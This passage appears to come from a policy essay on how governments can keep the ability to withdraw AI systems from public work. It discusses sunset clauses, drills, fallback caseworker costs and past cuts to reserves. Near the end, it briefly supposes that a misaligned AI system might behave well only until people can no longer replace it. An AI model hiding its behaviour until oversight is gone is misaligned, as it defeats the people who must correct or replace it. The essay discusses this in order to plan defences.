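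When Congress renewed FISA Section 702 in 2024, for example, it wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for searching Americans' data into the statute. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The renewal cannot account for the whole drop, because the FBI already had the procedures and searches had fallen to 5,518 in 2024.

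The Section 702 authority lapsed on 12 June 2026, after what EFF (2026) describes as months of temporary postponements. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on material collected under Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026). Collection continued after the lapse because a transition clause keeps existing court authorisations in force until they run out, probably on 17 March 2027. The lapse therefore does not prove that legislators will let even an important power expire, since Congress could miss the deadline without immediately losing the intelligence.

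The deadline did little to produce a fallback. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) reports that on 6 June, six days before the lapse, two Senate committee chairs asked the government to identify other ways of collecting the intelligence. The main legal alternative is a court order for each target, and there were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

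The deadline also failed to get all the evidence published. In April, two senators asked the government to publish the surveillance court's latest authorisation within 15 days, but by early December the government had not done so.

### What renewal should require

These cases suggest that a date alone is not enough. An agency should have to show, before the vote, that the function could continue without the AI system. The law could require two things:

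- A passed drill from the previous 12 months, set by an outside auditor. An older result would be less reliable because more of the people who took part would have left.
- A costed fallback. The agency would state who would do the work, how quickly they could start, what they would cost each year, and which budget would pay for them.

The auditor should publish both at least three months before the vote. Nearly half the states in the 1982 survey said they lacked adequate measures of agencies' performance, and an agency cannot produce a year of results in the few weeks before a vote.

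If the agency fails its drill, as the benefits agency did, ending the AI system's authority would make claimants depend on a fallback that had just proved inadequate. The law could instead allow one six-month extension, during which the agency could not automate more work and would have to fix the fallback and repeat the drill. After a second failure, the legislature could give another department the job and the money to build the fallback. That threat is more credible than a threat to end the system's authority, because legislators can carry it out without stopping payments.

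A legislature can usually override its own rule by passing another law, but it would have to vote openly to continue a system that the agency could not replace.

### Experimental laws and AI

An *experimental law* applies a new rule for a limited time, often to a limited group, so that legislators can evaluate it before deciding whether to extend it. The expiry may also depend on the result, which *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) calls a conditional sunset.

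For the benefits agency, a law could authorise AI decisions in half the offices, chosen at random, for three years. Reviewers could compare late payments and successful appeals across the two groups. They could not make this comparison under an ordinary sunset clause if every office switched at once. Caseworkers in the other offices would also stay practised at deciding claims, so the legislature could end the experiment without first rebuilding the workforce.

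A 2023 French law let the authorities test AI software that analyses camera footage for unusual events, such as crowd surges, until March 2025, a period that covered the Paris Olympics. Legislators considered the technology again after that date. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that opposes such surveillance, lists it among the main subjects of a security law that France's Constitutional Council approved almost in full in summer 2026. An experiment's end date therefore may not settle whether the government will keep using the technology.

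### Bargaining and uncertainty

Anyone able to block a renewal can demand something for allowing it. Baugus and Bose regard this as a strength because it gives legislatures influence over agencies that the executive would otherwise dominate. But the demands may have nothing to do with the system being renewed. Before Section 702 lapsed, Democrats refused to extend it while Bill Pulte, President Trump's choice for acting intelligence chief, was due to take over, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) and others reported. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* (2026) adds that Trump tied his support to an election bill.

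In November, supporters considered attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta (2026) notes in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that this would avoid waiting for a new Democratic majority that would probably demand reforms. A separate vote on each major AI authority would make both tactics harder, though no rule can stop legislators from trading votes.

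Expiry dates can also help a government get a bill passed. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* reports that government bills with sunset clauses pass significantly more often than government bills in general, and argues against using the clauses merely to overcome opposition. A minister might persuade doubtful legislators to accept AI decisions for three years, then dismiss the caseworkers in the first year. The law should forbid the agency to cut its fallback staff below the required number before the first renewal.

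Staff and suppliers have to plan around a sunset date without knowing whether the delegation will end then. Some staff will leave early, as Canada's pay advisors did. Suppliers may also be unsure what duties they still have to the government after a lapse. Section 702's transition clause preserves communications companies' duties and legal protection, but commentators still expected some companies to hesitate or go to court. A law on AI decisions should likewise state that the supplier's duties, pay and legal protection continue during the wind-up.

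A short term also raises the price. If the supplier spends £1.2 million setting up the benefits system and handles 520,000 claims a year, it needs about 77p per claim to recover that money over three years, compared with 38p over six. The agency can avoid most of that difference by paying for the setup separately, and it would then own more of what it needs to move the work elsewhere.

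## What the safeguards cost and whether budgets would keep them

A law that protects fallback staff until the first renewal only postpones the budget dispute. After three good years, a finance official will ask why the hypothetical benefits agency still pays 80 people to do by hand what software does for a few dollars a claim. To answer, the agency needs to know what its safeguards cost and have an idea of when they are worth it.

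### What the benefits agency would pay

Apart from the escrow fee, the amounts below are assumptions, in US dollars. A caseworker costs $100,000 a year, including pension and office space, so the 400 who once did the work cost $40 million a year. The supplier charges $5 a claim, or $2.6 million a year if the AI system decides every claim. The agency keeps 80 caseworkers in full practice by giving them a random fifth of the claims.

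| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80 caseworkers | $100,000 each | $8,000,000 |
| 24 trainees | $100,000 each, to replace people who leave | $2,400,000 |
| Second supplier's model | Connected, and tested on past claims every quarter | $500,000 |
| Drill, file check and outside audit | Mostly the time of specialists and auditors | $150,000 |
| Escrow | $2,000 fee, plus $48,000 to rebuild and test the system | $50,000 |
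| Supplier's fees saved | People decide 104,000 claims a year | −$520,000 |
| Total | | $10,580,000 |

Full automation without safeguards would save $37.4 million a year. With them, the agency saves about $26.8 million, so the safeguards reduce the saving by 28%. Nearly all of the money spent on safeguards pays for people. The second model, the drill, the audit and the escrow together cost as much as seven caseworkers.

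The drill is cheap because the permanent team just handles urgent claims instead of its routine ones for four weeks. The main extra cost is about $31,000 for the 560 hours specialists need to recheck 400 decisions. An agency that relied on reservists would also have to take them from other jobs. Four weeks' pay for the 26 who came to the drill described earlier would be about $200,000. There seems to be no published price for a real drill of this kind.

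Parallel running costs far more, but it is a one-time expense. If the agency keeps all 400 caseworkers for a year while it watches the new system, it spends $32 million on the 320 it will later release. That is most of a year's saving, which explains why executives are tempted to cut the overlap short, as Canada did when it moved up the end date of its transition to Dayforce.

### When a fallback pays for itself

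A fallback pays for itself when the expected loss it prevents each year exceeds its yearly cost:

break-even chance = yearly cost ÷ (loss without a fallback − loss with one)

Suppose a forced withdrawal would cost $200 million without a fallback and $40 million with one. The 80 caseworkers cost $8 million a year and would save $160 million in a forced withdrawal, so they are worth their cost if the chance of one is above 5% a year, or once in 20 years on average.

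Nobody has measured the $200 million, but one can check whether it is reasonable. If a replacement takes a year and there is no fallback, 104,000 urgent claims and 416,000 routine ones go undecided. The two assumed losses work out to about $1,540 for each urgent claim and $96 for each routine one. A family that waits months for food or rent money could easily lose more than $1,540. But the agency would probably avoid part of the loss by improvising, for example by paying every urgent applicant a flat sum.

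| What changes | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8m | $160m | 5% |
| The agency counts the whole package | $10.6m | $160m | 6.6% |
| A caseworker costs $70,000 | $5.6m | $160m | 3.5% |
| Staff are out of practice and prevent half as much | $8m | $80m | 10% |
| A replacement takes three months | $8m | $40m | 20% |
| A replacement takes two years | $8m | $320m | 2.5% |

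The length of the interruption matters most, and this weakens the case for the caseworkers. In many withdrawals, a second supplier's model could take over within days, and it costs only $500,000 a year. The caseworkers' benefit should therefore be counted only for withdrawals that the second model cannot cover, such as a court order that people must decide, or a loss of trust in AI models generally. If the chance of any forced withdrawal is 8% a year and the second model could handle three-quarters of them, the caseworkers are needed in only 2% of years. To justify their cost, they would then have to prevent a loss of $400 million each time, which on these assumptions means an interruption of two and a half years. That is a demanding condition, though it could be met if no AI system is acceptable and recruits need two years of training.

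No published figure exists for the yearly chance of either kind of withdrawal. The US break with Anthropic shows that a government can drop a supplier overnight, but one case is not enough to estimate a rate.

### Why standby capacity erodes

The $8 million cost appears in the agency's accounts every year, but the benefit appears only when the system is withdrawn. With a 5% yearly chance of withdrawal, a minister who dismisses the 80 caseworkers saves $32 million over a four-year term and has an 81% chance of leaving office before anyone needs them. If the system is withdrawn later, claimants and the minister's successor bear the loss. If the fallback is kept and works so well that claimants notice nothing, its critics can say the threat was exaggerated.

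*Governors were warned of a pandemic years ago, told to stockpile* (Levine, 2020) reports that US states let their pandemic reserves decline in this way. After the 2008 recession, federal preparedness grants fell by as much as 80% in some states. New leaders did not remember the earlier warnings, attention moved to hurricanes and cyberattacks, and some states held fewer drills. Many governors also assumed that the federal stockpile would cover them, although it was built for regional emergencies. Agencies that all name the same surge team as their fallback would be making the same assumption.

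Sahoo expects the erosion to go further, as institutions come to regard human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. Each removal leaves fewer people able to object to the next. In Sahoo's simulation, measures that help people contest AI decisions delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years, but do not prevent it. The simulation largely assumes this outcome, but institutions do have the incentive Sahoo describes.

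In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a US Agriculture Department official, called keeping a human in the loop untenable on budget grounds. Will reports that he said "we just don't have the resources anymore" and that the department also lacked contract support for it. Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, provided the agency had analysed its networks, kept a protected zone between them and the outside, and managed the risks well.

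Rojas is a security lead in IT who gave no figures, and his remark is not a budget decision. But he was talking about staff who check an AI system, and checking takes less staff time than doing the system's work. An agency that cannot pay for checking is unlikely to pay for a team that could replace the system.

### The arguments for and against redundancy

Political scientists have defended spare capacity in government since at least 1969, when Landau published *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The article opens with an emergency landing in which the plane's rudder had failed and the pilot steered with other parts of the aircraft. Landau thought that administrators who remove all duplication build organisations in which every part has to work perfectly.

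Adding backups can improve reliability faster than it raises costs. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military purchasing, quotes Landau's claim that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" can yield "geometric increases in reliability". If each system fails 10% of the time, two independent systems will fail together 1% of the time and three 0.1% of the time, while the cost only doubles or triples.

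Landau also argues that redundancy helps an organisation find its mistakes. According to a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), nobody could detect an error in an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts". At the benefits agency, caseworkers handle a random fifth of the claims, which gives managers a standard to compare the AI system against every week, even if the agency never withdraws the system.

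Backups often share a weakness, however. In 1989, fragments from a broken engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10, which the industry had considered impossible. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985), a book on redundancy in American public transport, argues that a backup still helps if failures are only partly linked. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.3, both models would wrongly refuse the same 3.7% of valid claims, compared with 10% for one model alone.

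Having a backup may also change how the people in it behave. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models a politician who can give one task to several agencies, each of which may leave the effort to the others. In the model, redundancy helps most when no agency shares the politician's aims, and less when even one nearly does. If that carries over to AI, a government gains most from keeping a human team as a backup when it is least sure of its AI system's aims.

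The efficiency case starts from the duplication governments already have. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, cites a count by Congress's auditor of 82 federal programmes to improve teacher quality and 47 for employment and job training. Coordinating such programmes costs money, and badly coordinated ones can undermine one another. Doran attributes most of the overlap to congressional committees, which create programmes to protect their jurisdiction and please constituents. Congress seldom discusses whether the duplication makes anything more reliable. It did fund a deliberate backup, a second engine maker for the F-35 fighter, but the House voted in 2011 to stop the funding.

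Doran's examples are a poor guide to standby capacity, because a teacher-training programme in one department cannot take over when another department's programme fails. But critics of duplication are right to ask what failure each backup covers, and the benefits agency can answer with drill results. Cost-conscious planners sometimes accept this kind of justification. A reader of Acquisition Talk points out that the United States kept three ways of delivering nuclear weapons under Robert McNamara's budgeting system, which is often blamed for hostility to duplication, because analysts thought the Soviet threat required them.

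### Reserves that governments cut

#### California's hospitals and ventilators

In 2006, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger proposed $400 million in one-time spending on emergency medical supplies, which the state's analyst questioned, according to California Healthline's *State Analyst Questions Emergency Preparedness Proposal*. California later spent more than $200 million on a reserve with 50 million masks, 2,400 ventilators and three mobile hospitals of 200 beds each. The state bought the equipment with one-time money, but it had to fund storage and maintenance every year, in competition with other spending.

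The Center for Public Integrity's *Q&A* (2020), an interview with a reporter who traced the records, puts the upkeep at about $5.8 million a year, less than 3% of the purchase cost. California cut this funding in 2011, when the state had a $26 billion deficit. The saving covered about 0.02% of that deficit.

The cut took $1.7 million from the hospitals, money that had paid for fresh supplies and for workers who could set the hospitals up within three days. In the Los Angeles Times' *Save California’s ‘hospitals in a box’* (2011), the state legislator Bonnie Lowenthal warned that unmaintained hospitals would be "as good as useless" in a disaster, because staff would first have to recalibrate the equipment and replace the medicines. California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals* says officials next considered a set-up time of five or seven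 days, cheaper warehouses, or shipping the hospitals to Haiti. Idyllwild Town Crier's *State stores emergency mobile hospitals no funds available* (2013) reports that by 2013 the state had removed the only one in southern California.

California gave away the ventilators in its stockpile and, according to an opinion article from the Hoover Institution, did not rebuild the stockpile when the state's revenues recovered. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, hospitals rationed masks and searched for ventilators.

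It is unclear how much harm the cut did. Hospitals did use tents from the mobile hospitals during the pandemic, and some nearly doubled their emergency space, according to ASPR TRACIE's *Augmenting Rural Hospital Capacity in California*. But the state might not have needed the extra beds. Thompson's *California Learns Costly Pandemic Lesson About Hospitals* reports that the state spent nearly $200 million on overflow sites that helped little, because ordinary hospitals could expand far more than planners had expected. The masks and ventilators are a stronger example of a false economy, though a former federal preparedness chief told Levine that no system could have prevented shortages when the whole world was buying the same goods.

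The federal government kept its ventilators but let the maintenance contract lapse in 2019. The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) reports that, as a result, 2,109 were unavailable when the pandemic came, while 10,000 others were ready. An escrow deposit that nobody tests could fail in the same way.

#### LORAN-C

LORAN-C was a network of powerful ground-based radio transmitters that ships and aircraft used to find their position. Satellite navigation (GPS) was more accurate, but its weak signals are easy to jam. In 2006, a team led by Bradford Parkinson, a principal designer of GPS, unanimously recommended an improved version called eLORAN as the national backup to GPS for the next 20 years. The US Coast Guard switched off most of the LORAN-C transmitters on 8 February 2010.

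Running the LORAN network cost about $36 million a year. *The End of an Era* (2010), an article in the measurement journal NCSLI Measure, explains why this was still too much. Few users remained, and manufacturers would not build eLORAN receivers until the government committed to the system, which made its value hard to demonstrate. In May 2009 President Obama cited LORAN as an example of government waste. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) adds that the system had no powerful contractors and brought few jobs to any legislator's district. Supporters had saved it several times since the 1990s, but a single defeat was enough to end it.

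A favourable cost-benefit estimate did not help eLORAN. A 2009 study for two federal departments, cited by supporters in Professional Mariner, put the system's benefits at 13 times its cost if one serious GPS failure occurred in 15 years. By that ratio, one failure in about 200 years would have justified the cost.

Congress had allowed the closure only if the Coast Guard certified that it would not harm safety at sea and the Department of Homeland Security certified that nobody needed the network as a backup. Both agencies appeared to want the network closed, so the condition protected very little. A 2018 law then ordered a new land-based backup for GPS timing, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations", as the official chronology *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN* records. In June 2026 a House subcommittee was still discussing possible complements to GPS, according to Inside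 GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026). In December, Inside GNSS+'s *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) again argued for a backup.

At $36 million a year, the closure has so far saved about $600 million, less the cost of dismantling the sites. There has been no long nationwide loss of GPS in that time, so it is not yet clear whether the decision was sound or lucky.

### Reserves that lasted

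When the 1989 earthquake closed the San Francisco Bay Bridge, commuters used other bridges and the parallel underwater rail tunnel. ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy* calls this spare capacity the most important lesson of the earthquake. Passengers used the tunnel every day and would have objected to its closure, so nobody had to justify keeping it as a reserve.

Airliners keep their spare engines for a similar reason. All the engines run on every flight, and safety authorities will not certify a plane that cannot cope with losing one, so an airline cannot remove an engine to save money in a bad year.

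A legal minimum can help preserve a reserve that isn't used daily, as oil stocks show. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and each government has to answer to the others. But the requirement doesn't protect stocks above the minimum. In 2016, when US stocks were above the required level, Congress ordered the sale of 25 million barrels from the national reserve to help pay for a law on medical research.

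These cases suggest that a reserve lasts longer when it is also useful in normal times, or when someone outside the budget process can block its removal. But the cases are few, and only the cuts followed by a disaster become famous. Governments have presumably closed many reserves that nobody missed.

### Which safeguards would survive

The table ranks the benefits agency's safeguards from the most to the least likely to survive ten years of tight budgets. The order is a judgement based on their cost and how often anyone uses them.

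| Safeguard | Cost | Use in a normal week | How it would erode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to override and suspend | Almost none | Caseworkers override decisions | Officials become reluctant to suspend |
| Exit clause and data rights | Little after signing | Buyers bargain with them | Buyers give them up at renewal |
| Take-over files | Little | Staff answer appeals from them | Nobody updates the manual |
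| Escrow | $50,000 a year | None | The agency pays the fee but drops the tests |
| Second supplier's model | $500,000 a year | Engineers compare results | Nobody reconnects it after an update |
| Drills and audits | $150,000 a year | None | Managers postpone them or make them easier |
| Caseworkers with a share of claims | $10.4m a year with trainees | They decide 2,000 claims | Managers shrink the share |
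| A year of parallel running | $32m once | The agency compares decisions | Executives shorten it |
| Staff kept only for emergencies | $100,000 each a year | None | A deficit ends it |

The safeguards near the top of the list mostly help the agency change supplier, while those near the bottom let people take over the work. The agency could therefore keep more than half of the list and still lose its ability to decide claims without AI.

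### Ways to protect the money

A *statutory minimum* would legally require the agency to keep a certain capacity. If the law requires 80 caseworkers, the agency can fill the posts with people who have never decided a claim. The law should instead require the agency to decide 2,000 urgent claims a week in a drill. The law on GPS timing shows the risk of a duty that applies only if funds are available, because such a duty lapses when budgets are tight.

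If money for the fallback is ring-fenced, managers cannot use it to cover shortfalls elsewhere, but legislators can still cut it. In California, Lowenthal wrote, members of both parties agreed to cut the hospitals' upkeep. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority can change. These would be harder to cut, but few countries will amend a constitution for this purpose, and the same protection would make it hard for a legislature to close a fallback that had become useless.

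A simpler link that may work better is a law letting the agency pay its AI supplier only in years when it has also funded the fallback. Cutting the $10.6 million for the fallback would then put $37.4 million in savings at risk, and the supplier would have a reason to lobby for the caseworkers. Legislators could repeal the link, but they would have to do so openly.

Outside auditors cannot supply money, but they can stop an agency from certifying that it doesn't need its own backup, as one did with LORAN. What auditors recommend depends partly on their instructions. Doran cites a count of duplicate programmes from an auditor whom Congress had told to look for duplication to eliminate. An auditor with those instructions would probably list the 80 caseworkers as a possible saving.

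Suppliers can pay some of the cost. The company that made California's three mobile hospitals waived its $1 million yearly maintenance fee in exchange for the right to lease out two of them. However, a leased hospital might have been in another state during an earthquake. An AI supplier could pay for escrow and export tests. It could not realistically pay for the caseworkers, because their $8 million cost, spread over the 416,000 claims the AI decides, would add $19 to a $5 fee. A supplier's payments also end if it goes bankrupt.

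Giving staff a second, daily use looks like the best of these protections, judging by the Bay Area's spare bridges and tunnel. But each claim the caseworkers decide still costs about $77, against $5 for the AI. The agency should therefore report that the team also provides an independent check on the AI's accuracy, a place to train newcomers, and a tested reserve. If it describes the caseworkers only as a slow way to process claims, whoever sets the budget will eventually cut them because they cost more.

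### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

An opponent of human standby can argue that it harms claimants even in normal times. Suppose, as in the drill, that caseworkers make serious errors in 2% of claims and the AI in 0.1%. A team that decides 104,000 claims a year would make about 2,000 more serious errors than the AI. The $8 million could also pay for emergency grants of $500 to 16,000 households. The opponent would have the agency help people who certainly need it now, rather than people who might need it if the AI is ever withdrawn.

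The agency can reduce the errors by checking human refusals against the AI's decisions, as it did in the drill. This costs about $5 a claim and leaves the caseworkers' practice intact. It would not catch every wrong approval, so some harm would remain.

The argument about money is harder to answer. If the chance of a withdrawal that only people can cover is 1% a year, the caseworkers cost $8 million and prevent an expected loss of $1.6 million, so the grants are a better use of public funds. An agency that accepts this estimate should keep the cheap safeguards and perhaps a core of 20 people. They would cost $2 million, decide 500 urgent claims a week and be able to teach recruits.

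The agency has one reason to cut more slowly than the calculation implies. It can dismiss trained caseworkers within months, but it needs two years to train new ones, and longer if nobody is left to teach them. When the probability is this uncertain, waiting for several years of evidence costs a known amount, while dismissing everyone too early could be impossible to correct in time. This supports keeping the team through the first renewal or two, but not forever if the AI system performs well, the second model passes its tests, and an independent review finds no sign of a fault common to both.

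Misalignment complicates this conclusion. A misaligned system might behave well only until people can no longer replace it, so years of good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave later. An agency that takes this possibility seriously has to treat the team as a security expense and decide how much to spend on it without a reliable estimate of the risk.

### Do safeguards encourage more delegation?

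Safeguards may also make it easier to hand over functions that a government should keep. A minister who can point to an exit clause, an escrow deposit and a passed drill will find it easier to propose AI decisions on child protection, even though the drill tested only benefit claims. Sahoo's model is a more general version of this worry, because its safeguards prolong the decline without changing where it ends.

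One answer is that governments delegate without safeguards anyway. Most high-impact AI uses in US agencies already lack some of the required information on risk measures. Another is that counting the full cost of safeguards discourages delegation. In the example, the safeguards reduce the yearly saving by more than a quarter, and for a small function with a few hundred cases a year they might eliminate it. The agency would then have a financial reason to leave the work with people.

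Both answers assume that the safeguards last. California bought its reserve with one-time money and cut the upkeep five years later. If an agency does the same, the safeguards will help win approval for the delegation but be gone when the government wants the function back. The legislature can reduce that risk by approving each function separately, after staff pass a drill in it, and by making the approval lapse if the agency stops funding those staff.
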